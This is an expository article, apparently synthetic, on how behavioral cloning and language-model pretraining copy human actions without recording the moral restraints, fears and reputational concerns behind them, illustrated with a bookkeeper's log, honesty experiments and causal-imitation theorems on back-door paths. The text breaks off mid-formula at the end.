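# Moral restraints as unobserved confounders in imitation learning

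## What imitation learning copies and what its data leave out

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from records of how someone else acted. Engineers use it when demonstrating a task is easier than defining good performance, and they have applied it to driving, helicopter flight and video games. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, also imitate people in the first stage of their training, when they learn to continue text as human writers did.

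What people do depends on more than the task, though. Someone may pass up a quick or profitable action because of conscience, fear of a penalty, or concern for their reputation. A *restraint* here means any of these motives when it stops a person from taking an action that would serve the task. Records of behavior seldom mention restraints, so an imitator copies behavior that restraints helped to shape, usually without data on the restraints themselves.

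Every month, a bookkeeper at a company that rents out apartments finds a few accounts that don't balance. She can write off a discrepancy, which means adjusting the books so that they agree, or she can investigate it, which may take her a day. The company's software logs the date, the account, the amount and her choice. One line reads: March 14, tenant deposits, $180 over, investigated. The line omits the phone call that morning in which she learned that the $180 belonged to a former tenant. It also omits her scruples about keeping other people's money, her fear of an audit, and her wish to be thought honest. Some months later the same account is again $180 over. This time the bank calls, she learns that the money is the company's own, and she writes it off. The two lines differ only in the date and her choice. The log also has no column for plans she rejected or never thought of, such as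 pocketing the money.

### From a log to a policy

Each month of the log is a *demonstration*, a recorded sequence of situations and the actions a person took in them. Robotics engineers usually collect demonstrations by having someone steer the machine with a joystick while software records the machine's sensor readings and the person's actions. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, points out that this setup yields pairs of situation and action without access to the expert's internal decision-making. Not needing that access is convenient for a robotics engineer, but the missing information is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the bookkeeper.

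A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action $a$ in each situation $s$, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. *Behavioral cloning* is the simplest way to learn a policy from demonstrations. It trains a model to predict the person's action in each recorded situation, treating that action as correct. The resulting policy is called the *clone*.

The method was developed around skills that Sammut (1996), in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, called "sub-cognitive", meaning that they take practice but people generally exercise them without thinking. *Behavioural Cloning*, a page from the University of New South Wales, whose researchers cloned the behavior of pilots in flight simulators, describes a log that stores each action "along with the situation that gave rise to the action". This description assumes that the recorded situation produced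 the action. The assumption is reasonable for flying, because the pilot reacts to instruments whose readings the simulator can store. A bookkeeper who hesitates over a stranger's deposit is thinking about her choice, and much of what determines it never enters the software.

In its standard form, behavioral cloning looks for the policy under which the recorded actions are most probable. If the log holds $M$ pairs $(s_j, a_j)$ and the model has adjustable parameters $\theta$, training searches for the $\theta$ that maximizes

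$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ln \pi_\theta(a_j \mid s_j),$$

the average log-probability of the demonstrator's action given the recorded situation. The logarithm makes confident mistakes expensive: a policy that gives almost no probability to something the person did loses heavily on that line.

Suppose 100 lines of the log agree in every recorded respect that bears on the choice, and that the bookkeeper investigated 70 and wrote off the other 30. A clone that investigates with probability $p$ scores $0.7 \ln p + 0.3 \ln(1-p)$. The score is about −0.69 at $p = 0.5$ and about −0.76 at $p = 0.9$. It reaches its maximum, about −0.61, at $p = 0.7$, so the clone learns the bookkeeper's own rate. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, it will match her rate for every kind of situation that can be distinguished from the log. Whatever separated the 70 cases from the 30 does not enter the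 formula.

Cloning also does not use the result of the action, and the log does not record whether the tenant got the money back. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes the general situation, in which the learner sees no reward but aims to do about as well as the expert on a reward that stays hidden. Santana presents cloning as assuming that the expert acts optimally, whereas Foster and colleagues allow any expert and measure only how far the clone falls short of that expert. The second view suits the bookkeeper better, because she is far from optimal when judged by how fast she closes the books, and her scruples are part of the reason.

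### Language models as imitators

A language model handles text as a string of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. During *pretraining*, the first stage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far, and training raises the log-probability of the token that the writer actually used. Call the text so far the situation and the next token the action, and this is the cloning formula again. The correspondence extends to whole documents. By the chain rule of probability, the log-probability of a text $w_1, \dots, w_T$ is a sum over its tokens,

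$$\ln p(w_1, \dots, w_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \pi_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

so a model that maximizes the probability of a library is cloning the library's authors one token at a time.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) classifies next-token prediction as a special case of behavior cloning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) classifies both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning the same way. Supervised fine-tuning is a later stage in which developers continue training the model on examples of the behavior they want.

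A language model, however, copies only writing. If the bookkeeper's log were in its training corpus, the model would learn which word tends to follow "tenant deposits, $180 over", but it would learn no more about her from those lines than a clone trained on the log would. But a corpus also contains diaries, novels, court testimony and letters of apology, in which people describe what they were thinking before they acted or held back.

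Developers seldom stop at imitation. In *reinforcement learning* the model produces its own outputs, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) writes the objective as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim D,\; o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\,[\,r(o)\,],$$

the expected reward $r$ of an output $o$ that the model itself generates in response to a prompt $q$. No recorded human action appears in the expression. The reward may come from a program that compares the output with a reference answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback it comes from a second model: as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains, annotators supply judgments of answers, the second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and its predictions then guide the training of the first. A preference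 is itself a human act whose reasons may go unrecorded, so the problem of missing causes can come back at this stage in another form.

Imitation and reward-based training can pull a model in different directions. A clone of the bookkeeper investigates about 70 percent of the time in the cases above because she did. A system rewarded for every discrepancy it closes in a day would learn to write nearly everything off, and one rewarded for money returned to its owner would learn to investigate more than she does. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later, reward-based stage of training, opens with a failure of pure copying. A model was fine-tuned on thousands of traces in which an expert searched the web, found the results thin, searched again with a better query and only then answered. It produced text that looked just like the traces, with a neat query and a confident answer, but when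 given a real question, it sounded right without being right. The second query may be the only sign in such a trace that the expert judged the first results to be thin.

Present-day models start from imitation but are not trained by it alone. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes imitation as the predominant method in both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. But according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the International AI Safety Report, gains in capability come increasingly from post-training, the refinement of a model after its initial training.

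### Hidden causes, confounders and distribution shift

The phone call, the scruples, the fear and the wish to seem honest are all *hidden causes of action*, meaning they influenced what the bookkeeper did but were not recorded. Some hidden causes are also *confounders*, variables that influence both the action and the outcome used to judge it. A confounder is *unobserved* if the data omit it.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, illustrate the idea with drone footage of highway traffic, from which a program is to learn when a driver should accelerate. A simplified version of their causal diagram has three points: the driver's action, the outcome, and the tail light of the car in front, which the driver can see and the drone cannot. An arrow runs from the action to the outcome because accelerating changes the gap between the cars.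 Another runs from the tail light to the action because the driver reacts to the light. A third runs from the tail light to the outcome because the light stands for braking by the car in front, which changes the gap whatever the driver behind does. The tail light is a confounder because it has arrows to both the action and the outcome. Without the arrow to the outcome, it would still be a hidden cause of the action but not a confounder.

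*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives numbers for both versions. In the first, random slips that affect nothing else make the driver accelerate nine times in ten, and a clone that accelerates equally often gets the same expected reward. In the second, the car in front brakes half the time, and the driver accelerates only when it does not, which is always the right choice. The clone cannot see the brake light, so it accelerates at random half the time and gets half the driver's expected reward. These toy cases, with one yes-or-no decision and no other recorded information, show that a hidden cause can make a clone perform much worse or have no effect on its performance, but they don't show how often either happens.

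In the bookkeeper's office, whose money it was plays the role of the tail light. She learned this from the phone call, which led her to investigate, and the same fact determines whether a write-off would cost a tenant $180. Her scruples have a clear arrow to the action, but an arrow to the outcome is harder to find, because the tenant loses the same amount however she feels about it. An approaching audit might have both arrows, because it frightens her into investigating and the auditors may catch a bad write-off themselves. Whether a confounder does damage also depends on what else the log records.

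A clone can also fail because of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the clone meets in use. This problem is easy to confuse with hidden causes. Sometimes the clone's own errors produce the shift. A self-driving car that steers slightly wrong ends up a little nearer the edge of the road than the human driver ever was, where it has fewer examples to go by and steers worse. Similarly, the bookkeeper's clone could write off an error in March that she would have traced, and then face an April ledger unlike any in the log. The shift can also come from outside, for instance if the company moves the clone to a branch that no auditor visits.

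Analyses disagree about how badly such errors build up. In the older worst-case analysis, one early mistake can spoil every later step, so doubling the number of decisions may quadruple the expected loss. Foster and colleagues proved a better bound for cloning with the log-probability objective, one that does not grow with the length of the task if the total reward at stake stays fixed and one set of parameters serves for all steps. The proof assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy, and every policy in their framework takes the recorded situation as its input. They do not discuss causes that the record omits, so applying their result to the bookkeeper goes beyond their paper. But a choice that depends on a phone call is not a function of what the log contains, so the guarantee does not automatically apply to her. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction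 Barrier* studies learners that cannot represent the expert's policy, and describes cases in which next-token prediction fails to learn anything useful although a good model exists.

A common remedy for distribution shift is to let the clone act and have the expert supply the right action for each situation it gets into. Santana reports that this procedure, DAgger, beat plain cloning in a racing game and a platform game. Applied to the bookkeeper, it would add many lines to the log, including some for odd ledgers she would never have produced herself, but those lines would still leave out her reasons.

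A company that plans to let a clone keep its books therefore needs to know whether the recorded columns are enough to train an accurate copy without the phone call, the scruples, the fear and the wish to seem honest. If they are not, a learner could perhaps infer what is missing from the pattern of her choices over several years, such as a burst of investigations before every audit. People have also written a great deal about why they did one thing and held back from another, and that text might contain the causes that the log omits.

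## How conscience, fear and reputation change what people do

The bookkeeper's scruples, her fear of an audit and her wish to seem honest matter to a clone only if they change what she does. Experimenters can check this by treating a restraint as a variable. They give everyone the same visible task, change how strongly one restraint bears on it, and compare the choices. Write $h$ for the state of the restraint. The experiment compares $P(a \mid s, h)$ at two values of $h$ in a single situation $s$. A log with no column for $h$ yields only the average,

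$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_h P(h \mid s)\, P(a \mid s, h),$$

which is also what a clone learns from the log. The bookkeeper's 70 percent could be a steady 70 percent. It could equally be 100 percent in the half of the cases that came up before an audit and 40 percent in the rest.

Conscience is a person's own judgment of an act, and it should operate even when nobody else could find out about it. Fear depends on the chance and size of a penalty. Concern for reputation depends on what other people would think, even if they could do nothing about it. Actual motives often fit more than one of these categories, and some of the best-known experiments change two restraints at once.

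### Conscience

A test of conscience requires a situation in which nobody can catch a lie. In Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's 2013 design, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number, and earns more for a higher one. The experimenter can't tell whether any one report is true, but knows how often each number should come up, and so can measure over-reporting in a group. If each pip pays $1, an honest group averages about $3.50 per person, and a group that cares only about money averages $6.

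Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies that used die rolls, coin flips or similar draws, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. To compare them, they put every report on a common scale. For a report that pays $\pi$, at least as much as honest reporting pays on average, the standardized report is

$$\frac{\pi - E[\pi_{\text{truthful}}]}{\pi_{\max} - E[\pi_{\text{truthful}}]},$$

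so 0 corresponds to the honest average and 1 to the most profitable report. The average across all participants was 0.234. With the $1 die, that is about $4.09 per person, so people gave up roughly three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Larger stakes hardly mattered: the amount at stake ranged from a few cents to $50, and an extra dollar moved the standardized report by about 0.005 or less. When people made the same kind of report repeatedly, they claimed less, not more.

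The pattern of lies suggests that conscience is not the only restraint. In nearly all the die-roll treatments, participants reported a five more often than one time in six. Some of them apparently lied but did not claim the maximum, which makes sense for someone who also wants to look honest.

Abeler and colleagues separated the two motives in new experiments with more than 1,600 people. In one, participants drew from an urn and reported whether they had drawn the high-paying result. When the share of high-paying draws rose from 10 to 60 percent, the share of people who lied to get the money rose by almost 30 percentage points. An aversion to lying itself can't explain this, because the lie is the same in both cases, but a fear of being suspected can. Suppose that 100 people draw and 20 of the losers claim to have won. If 10 people really won, two-thirds of the claims are false. If 60 won,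 only a quarter are, so a claim to have won is less suspicious.

In another test, a computer made the draw, so the researchers could later check the reports against the true results. Participants over-reported significantly less. A double-blind procedure kept their names separate from their answers, so they had little reason to fear being excluded from later experiments. The researchers also shifted people's beliefs about how often others claimed the high payment, by more than 20 percentage points, but this did not change what people reported.

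Of the many models that Abeler and colleagues considered, two survived all the tests, and both combine a wish to be honest with a wish to be seen as honest. A simple version of one of them gives a person who draws $\omega$ and reports $r$ the utility

$$r - c\,\mathbf{1}[r \neq \omega] - k\,\Lambda(r).$$

The first term is the payment. The second represents conscience and is a fixed penalty $c$ that applies only if the report is false. The third represents reputation, where $\Lambda(r)$ is the share of people reporting $r$ who are lying and $k$ is how much the person minds being suspected of lying. The model reproduced the data only when it included both conscience and reputation.

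In *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) tested honesty outside the laboratory, in banks, hotels, museums, post offices and police stations in 355 cities in 40 countries. At each counter, an assistant said he had found a wallet around the corner and left it with an employee. The assistants turned in 17,303 transparent wallets this way, some with no money and others with the local equivalent of $13.45. Employees emailed the supposed owner for about 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with money. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also used wallets with $94.15. Employees in those countries emailed the owner for 46 percent of the wallets with no money, 61 percent of those with the smaller sum and 72 percent of those with the larger one.

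The researchers asked 279 prominent economists and a sample of the public to predict the result for the United States, and most got it wrong. Only 29 percent of the economists and 18 percent of the public sample expected the rate to rise with the amount of money. On average, the economists predicted that it would stay at 69 percent, then dip to 66 percent for the largest sum. The public sample predicted a steeper fall, from 73 percent to 55 percent.

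Cohn and colleagues explain the result by two parts of conscience. One is concern for the owner, which they tested by leaving the key out of some wallets. A key is useful only to its owner, and people were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet that contained one. The other is reluctance to see oneself as a thief. In surveys, people rated keeping a wallet as more like stealing when it held more money. The key made no reliable difference to this rating. More money therefore makes keeping the wallet both more tempting and more shameful, and in this setting the shame increased more than the temptation did.

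Fear of punishment does not seem to account for the difference. Security cameras, bystanders and state laws on lost property did not explain why wallets with money came back more often, although the researchers did not assign any of these at random. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, suggests that employees may instead have copied the person they had just watched hand in the wallet. Employees saw that example whether or not the wallet held money, so it could explain the difference only if it influenced them more when there was money, which is possible. The study also counted only emails to the owner, so its data do not distinguish employees who kept the wallet for themselves from those who put it in a drawer and waited for the owner to turn up.

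The wallets are relevant to the bookkeeper because her log records the amount of money. If larger sums weigh more heavily on her conscience, a clone can learn that part of the pattern from the amount column without any data on conscience. Her log has no column for anything that, like the key, makes the loss matter to a particular person.

### Fear of detection

The standard economic model of tax evasion is a calculation. Suppose hiding some income saves a tax of $t$, and someone caught hiding it has to pay the tax plus a fine $f$. If the chance of being caught is $p$, hiding the income pays on average when

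$$t > p\,(t + f).$$

If the fine equals the tax, cheating pays as long as the chance of detection, $p$, is below one half. A change in $p$ can reverse the decision while the income, the tax rate and the form stay the same.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, changed $p$ directly. They randomly chose half of a sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers for a thorough audit and did not audit the rest. The next year they sent randomly chosen people in both groups letters warning of a 50 or 100 percent chance of an audit, while a comparison group received no letter. People who got a letter declared more of the income they had to report themselves, and the effect was larger when the stated chance was higher. Those audited the year before also declared more. Apart from chance differences, the groups differed only in the audit risk they expected, which tax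 returns don't record.

The audits also showed that evasion varied with who reports the income. According to *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, evasion was between 0.2 and 0.9 percent for types of income that an employer, bank or other third party also reports to the tax authority, and about 37 percent for income that only the taxpayer reports. Self-reported income made up about 5 percent of all income but accounted for 87 percent of the detected evasion. Kleven and colleagues conclude that Danes evade little tax mainly because they can't easily cheat, and only secondarily because they are unwilling to.

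That conclusion is uncertain because nobody assigned people their type of income at random, and the self-employed may differ from wage earners in other ways. It also seems at odds with the die-roll results, where most of the possible cheating didn't happen although nobody could catch it. Perhaps people feel differently about leaving out a line on a tax form than about stating a false number to a researcher. Conscience may explain some of the 63 percent of self-reported income that people did declare, but they also faced a risk of audit, so we can't tell from that figure how much.

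The bookkeeper is in a similar position. For some accounts the bank holds a matching record, which works like an employer's report to the tax office and would make a bad write-off easy to spot. For others her own entry is the only evidence. If she is more careful with the first kind, the log will show that she treats the two kinds of account differently, but it won't record that the risk of detection was the reason.

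### Reputation

In the *dictator game*, one person receives money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has to accept the decision. Someone who cares only about money would give nothing, yet in early experiments many players gave a substantial share. In most of those experiments the two players could not identify each other, but the experimenter could see how much each player gave.

Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, hid each player's choice from the experimenter as well. Each session had 14 players in one room, 14 in another, and a monitor drawn from among the participants. The monitor handed each player in the first room a plain envelope. Twelve envelopes held ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper, and two held only blank slips. Each of these players opened the envelope inside a large cardboard box, kept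 ten pieces of paper in any mix, and returned the rest, so all the returned envelopes felt equally thick. Even a recipient who found only blanks couldn't know whether the other player had been selfish or had received no money.

Of the 36 players who had money to divide, two-thirds gave nothing and only two split it equally. They gave less than players in every other treatment. The difference was significant in every comparison except the one with players who had earned their role by doing well in a quiz ($p = 0.09$), which had itself lowered giving. *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera* (2017) reports that 97 percent of dictators kept everything in later work by Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren that combined full anonymity with earned money and high stakes.

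Hoffman and colleagues thought an experimenter's presence might matter for two reasons. Players could worry about seeming greedy, or they could suspect that a selfish choice would keep them from being invited to later paid experiments. The first is a concern for reputation and the second is fear of a sanction. The cardboard box removed both, so the drop in giving measures their combined effect.

Researchers also disagree about how much people give when nobody can know what they gave. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that generosity in these games comes mainly from people's expectations about others, not from a private taste for fairness. But Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002), in *Hardnose the Dictator*, point out that players in a fully anonymous game from the same research program still shared the money in about 40 percent of cases. Koch and Normann (2005) ran a version in which recipients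 did not know they were in an experiment. Players gave as much as in an ordinary double-blind game, which suggests that those who still give have their own reasons. On this evidence, being observed accounts for much of the generosity in the usual version of the game, but a minority of players would be generous anyway.

Some psychologists have argued that concern for reputation is so deeply ingrained that a picture of a pair of eyes can trigger it. Northover, Pedersen and colleagues (2017) tested this claim with two meta-analyses in *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity*. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Northover reports that one covered how much people gave (26 experiments, 2,732 people) and the other whether they gave anything (27 experiments, 19,512 people). Neither found a significant effect. Earlier papers had often reported an effect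 only under special conditions, and those conditions were inconsistent. In one study the eyes had an effect when few people were around, and in another when many were.

Nettle (2022), in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, objects that the generosity meta-analyses left out field studies like those he had worked on. He accepts that the effect is fragile in economic games, but argues that only replications under the right conditions can settle whether it is real elsewhere. *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?*, a later meta-analysis of 15 experiments with 2,035 people, reports that images of eyes reduced antisocial behavior by 35 percent. It may be easier for such images to stop people from littering or stealing than to make them give. In either case, the images are a weak test of reputation, because they add no real observer whose opinion could matter. Northover herself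 accepts that people act differently when they know a real person is watching.

### What the records show of each restraint

The experiments point to four factors that strengthen or weaken a restraint. How each factor affects a clone also depends on whether ordinary records contain it and whether it is a confounder, with its own effect on the outcome. The experimenters studied neither question, so the last two columns below are inferences from the bookkeeper's case.

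| Factor | Evidence that it changes conduct | Does an ordinary log show it? | Does it also affect the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own scruples | Some dictators give even when nobody can know | No; at most it shows who made the entry | Usually not: the tenant loses the same $180 whatever the bookkeeper feels |
| Perceived harm | A key in the wallet adds 9.2 points (Cohn and colleagues) | In part: the amount, but not whose money it is | Yes: whose money it is decides who loses by a write-off |
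| Chance of detection | Audit warnings raise declared income (Kleven and colleagues) | Seldom; audit dates may be in another file | Yes, if auditors also correct mistakes |
| Audience | Giving falls when nobody can see the choice (Hoffman and colleagues) | Seldom; some systems store a reviewer's name | Only if the reader can step in and change the result |

Perceived harm can differ from actual harm. The bookkeeper acts on her belief about whose money it is, but the harm to the tenant depends on whose money it actually is. Her belief usually matches the fact because the phone call informed her correctly. If the caller had been wrong, she would still have investigated, but the loss would have depended on who really owned the money.

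In all these experiments, the die or the wallet also made the selfish option obvious to everyone. The experiments therefore can't measure whether conscience keeps some people from ever thinking of a dishonest plan.

### Demonstrators who know about the recording

Reputation can also affect the data before any learner sees them. People may act differently when they know that someone is watching or keeping a record, which is called the *observer effect*. A drone high above a highway probably has little effect on the drivers below. But a person hired to demonstrate a task knows what the recording is for, and the bookkeeper knows that her name is next to every entry.

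The computerized draw in the experiments by Abeler and colleagues comes closest to her situation. The only change was that a record of the truth existed, and people lied less. *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera* studies the other extreme, using players in a shopping mall who let the experimenters film them and show the recording on the Internet. Their offers were high compared with those in other experiments, and a fair number of players gave away everything. This evidence is weaker, partly because the comparison is with other studies and partly because people willing to appear on camera may have been more generous from the start. Being filmed also does not restrain everyone, since a fair number of players kept everything.

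None of these researchers was collecting data to train a machine, but the consequence for a clone follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose the bookkeeper investigates with probability $\pi_1$ when she knows that others will see the entry and $\pi_0$ when she doesn't expect anyone to look. If a share $w$ of all her decisions are visible in this way, but a share $q$ of those in the data are, then the clone's rate differs from her true rate by

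$$(q - w)(\pi_1 - \pi_0).$$

Suppose the software logs 100 discrepancies, all visible to her manager, and she investigates 70 of them. Another 100 of the same kind pass through a paper petty-cash book that nobody reads, and she investigates 40 of those. Here $q = 1$ and $w = 0.5$. She investigates 55 percent of all the discrepancies, and her clone investigates 70 percent. The difference is $0.5 \times 0.3$, or 15 percentage points.

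The difference disappears if being seen doesn't affect her, and it may shrink as she gets used to the software. The log can't reveal how large it is, because every decision in it was visible and there are no unseen ones to compare. Published writing has a similar slant, since its authors expect readers. (Whether language models themselves act differently when they seem to be under test is a separate matter.)

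An employer might welcome a clone that handles the petty-cash book as carefully as the bookkeeper handles the entries her manager reads. But using the clone to estimate how many petty-cash discrepancies the bookkeeper investigated would give 70 out of 100, when she investigated 40.

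## When a hidden restraint makes behavioral cloning fail

A clone can investigate as often as the bookkeeper did and still leave the accounts in a worse state, because the results depend on which discrepancies it investigates as well as how many. Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023), in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, give an example from driving. A driver chooses her speed partly by the speed limit. If the recordings omit the limit, a clone learns something like her average speed, which could make it crash on a winding road or hold up traffic on a highway. If the car had been on automatic cruise control, the limit would not have influenced what she did, and omitting it from the recordings would have done no harm.

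Zhang and colleagues, who devised the tail-light example, worked out when such an omission harms imitation. They studied sensors that miss something the demonstrator could see. They do not discuss conscience, fear or reputation, so applying their theorems to those motives goes beyond their paper.

### What counts as a successful copy

Their framework starts from a *structural causal model*, a list of variables with a rule for how each one gets its value. In the bookkeeper's office, one rule makes her choice depend on the account, the phone call and her scruples, and another makes the result depend on her choice and on whose money it was. Formally, the model is written $\langle U, V, F, P(u) \rangle$. $V$ contains the variables that the model explains, $F$ contains their rules, $U$ contains unexplained background influences, and $P(u)$ gives the probabilities of those influences. A *partially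 observable* structural causal model also divides $V$ into observed and unobserved variables.

The causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose rule uses it. It shows which variables influence which others, but not how strong each influence is or whether it is positive or negative.

Replacing the bookkeeper with a clone changes only how the choice $X$ is made. Her choice depended on the account, the call and her scruples, whereas the clone draws it from a policy $\pi(x \mid z)$, where $z$ stands for recorded variables that the choice does not influence. The notation $do(\pi)$ denotes this replacement, and $P(y \mid do(\pi))$ is the probability of the outcome $y$ under the policy.

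Zhang and colleagues prove that if the data omit the outcome $Y$ by which someone will judge the work, nobody can compute from them how well a given policy would do, however much data they have. The learner therefore aims to match the demonstrator. An outcome is *imitable*, for a given causal diagram, if the recorded data determine a policy $\pi$ for which

$$P(y \mid do(\pi)) = P(y)$$

in every model that fits the diagram. The left side describes the outcomes with the clone in charge, and the right side describes the outcomes with the demonstrator in charge.

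The words "in every model" make this definition demanding. A policy that matches the bookkeeper's results does not count if the learner would have needed to know the hidden rules to pick it.

### Back-door paths

Zhang and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that cloning works if the learner observes every variable that directly influenced the action, and any remaining influence on the action, such as a random slip of the hand, is unconnected to the other variables. This is a causal justification for ordinary behavioral cloning, but the bookkeeper's log does not meet the condition.

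Theorem 2 covers demonstrators who knew things the data don't record. It uses a *back-door path*, a route through the diagram that links the action to the outcome and begins with an arrow pointing into the action. On the highway, one such path runs from the driver's action back to the tail light and then to the outcome. Because of this path, the action and the outcome are associated for a reason other than the action's effect.

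A recorded variable can block a back-door path. If the footage showed the tail light, a learner could look separately at the cases with the light on and the cases with it off, and within each group the light could no longer create a link between action and outcome. (Some recorded variables have the reverse effect and open a path when the clone uses them, which is one way for a clone to go wrong by relying on a misleading cue.)

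According to Theorem 2, the outcome is imitable if and only if some set $Z$ of recorded variables blocks every back-door path from the action to the outcome. If such a set exists, the clone trained on it, with $\pi(x \mid z) = P(x \mid z)$, matches the demonstrator.

The "if" part takes only a few lines to prove. When $Z$ blocks every back-door path, the outcome in cases with the same $z$ is equally likely whether the demonstrator chose $x$ or someone imposed it. The demonstrator's outcomes therefore follow

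$$P(y) = \sum_{x,z} P(z)\, P(x \mid z)\, P(y \mid do(x), z).$$

The clone's policy $\pi(x \mid z)$ equals the middle factor, $P(x \mid z)$. Substituting it leaves the sum's value unchanged and gives the formula for $P(y \mid do(\pi))$.

For the "only if" part, suppose that no recorded set blocks every path. Zhang and colleagues show how to build a model that fits the diagram, in which the demonstrator always gets the good outcome and every policy that uses the recorded variables gets it half the time. One such model is enough to rule out imitability, which requires success in every model that fits the diagram.

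The condition is easy to check once the diagram is known. Jamshidi and colleagues point out that it is enough to test the set of all available inputs that are direct or indirect causes of the action or the outcome. If that set fails, every other set fails too.

### The tail light with other information recorded

In the simple version of the tail-light example, the clone had no recorded information. In the original version by Zhang and colleagues, it has the drone's record of both cars' speeds and positions, $Z$, but not of the tail light, $L$. Every variable is 0 or 1, and the reward $Y$ is 1 when an odd number of $X$, $Z$ and $L$ equal 1. This rule is unrealistic, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. The driver knows both $Z$ and $L$ and always picks the action $X$ that earns the reward.

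| Speeds and positions ($Z$) | Tail light ($L$) | Driver's action ($X$) | Driver's reward ($Y$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The four rows are equally likely, so the driver's average reward is 1. The footage lacks the column for $L$. The driver chose each action half the time both when $Z = 0$ and when $Z = 1$, so the clone learns to choose at random. Its choices no longer depend on the tail light, and its average reward is 0.5. Every policy that uses only $Z$ has the same average, because each action is right half the time whatever $Z$ is. More footage would not raise this average, because it would only give a more precise estimate of how often the driver chooses each action.

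Now suppose the tail light influences the driver but not the outcome. Zhang and colleagues show that $Z$ is then sufficient for imitation, even though the data still omit the light.

Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, describe another harmless omission. A driver reacts to car horns, which a video recording does not capture. The positions of the surrounding cars determine when a horn sounds, so the missing sound matters only if the recording also lacks one of those positions. If cameras cover the front, rear and side, a clone can learn the driver's responses from the positions and match the driver's perfect score. Without the side camera, every policy scores 0.5.

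### A scruple that affects only the action

Suppose the rental company has two bookkeepers who share a login. The software assigns discrepancies to them at random, and neither can find out whose money is involved before choosing whether to investigate a discrepancy or write it off. One is scrupulous and investigates every discrepancy, while the other investigates 40 percent. Half of the discrepancies involve a tenant's money, which the tenant loses if the bookkeeper writes the discrepancy off.

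The two bookkeepers each handle 50 of 100 discrepancies. The scrupulous one writes off none. Her colleague writes off 30, and on average 15 of those involve a tenant's money. The log contains 70 investigations and 30 write-offs, so the clone writes off 30 discrepancies at random, and on average 15 of those also involve a tenant's money.

Theorem 2 leads to the same conclusion without the numbers. Scruples affect the outcome only through the action, so they are a hidden cause of the action but not a confounder. The clone therefore reproduces the rates of good and bad outcomes without any data on scruples.

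The clone matches the two bookkeepers together but not each one separately. All the losses under human bookkeeping come from one person, whereas the clone spreads them evenly. A tenant whose account had always gone to the scrupulous bookkeeper would be worse off with the clone.

The match also depends on random assignment. A manager might give the scrupulous bookkeeper the accounts in which tenants' money appears most often. Scruples and ownership would then be correlated through a back-door path that runs through the manager's decision. If the manager based that decision only on the account, conditioning on the account column would block the path.

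### A restraint that responds to an unrecorded fact

The original bookkeeper works alone and gets phone calls. Suppose half of her discrepancies are harmless, so nobody loses money if she writes them off, and the other half involve a tenant's money. She always learns from the calls which is which, so she writes off the harmless half and investigates the rest. If nothing in the log helps distinguish the two halves, a clone learns to write off half of all discrepancies at random.

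| Result per 100 discrepancies | Bookkeeper | Clone |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless and written off | 50 | 25 |
| Harmless but investigated | 0 | 25 |
| Tenant's money and investigated | 50 | 25 |
| Tenant's money but written off | 0 | 25 |

The clone writes off money no more often than she did, but in a quarter of all cases it wrongly writes off someone's money, and in another quarter it wastes a day. The back-door path runs from her choice to the phone call, then to whose money it was, then to the result. The log records neither the phone call nor whose money it was.

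A cleverer learner could not solve the problem with the same log. A dishonest bookkeeper could use the calls to find the tenants' money, write off exactly that half and keep it. The causal diagram would have the same arrows as before, and the log would look the same, with half of the discrepancies written off. But the honest bookkeeper's tenants never lose money, while the thief's tenants lose money in 50 cases out of 100. A policy that writes off a share $p$ at random costs tenants money in $50p$ cases out of 100. This matches the honest bookkeeper only if $p = 0$ and the thief only if $p = 1$, so no policy matches both. The log doesn't show which bookkeeper produced it, so the outcome is not imitable.

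The company could protect every tenant by having the clone investigate every discrepancy. That would take 50 unnecessary days for every 100 discrepancies, and a learner would not have learned to do it from the log.

The size of the damage depends on how common tenants' money is. If a share $t$ of discrepancies involve it and the bookkeeper never makes a mistake, the clone writes off a share $1 - t$ at random and is wrong to do so in

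$$t(1 - t)$$

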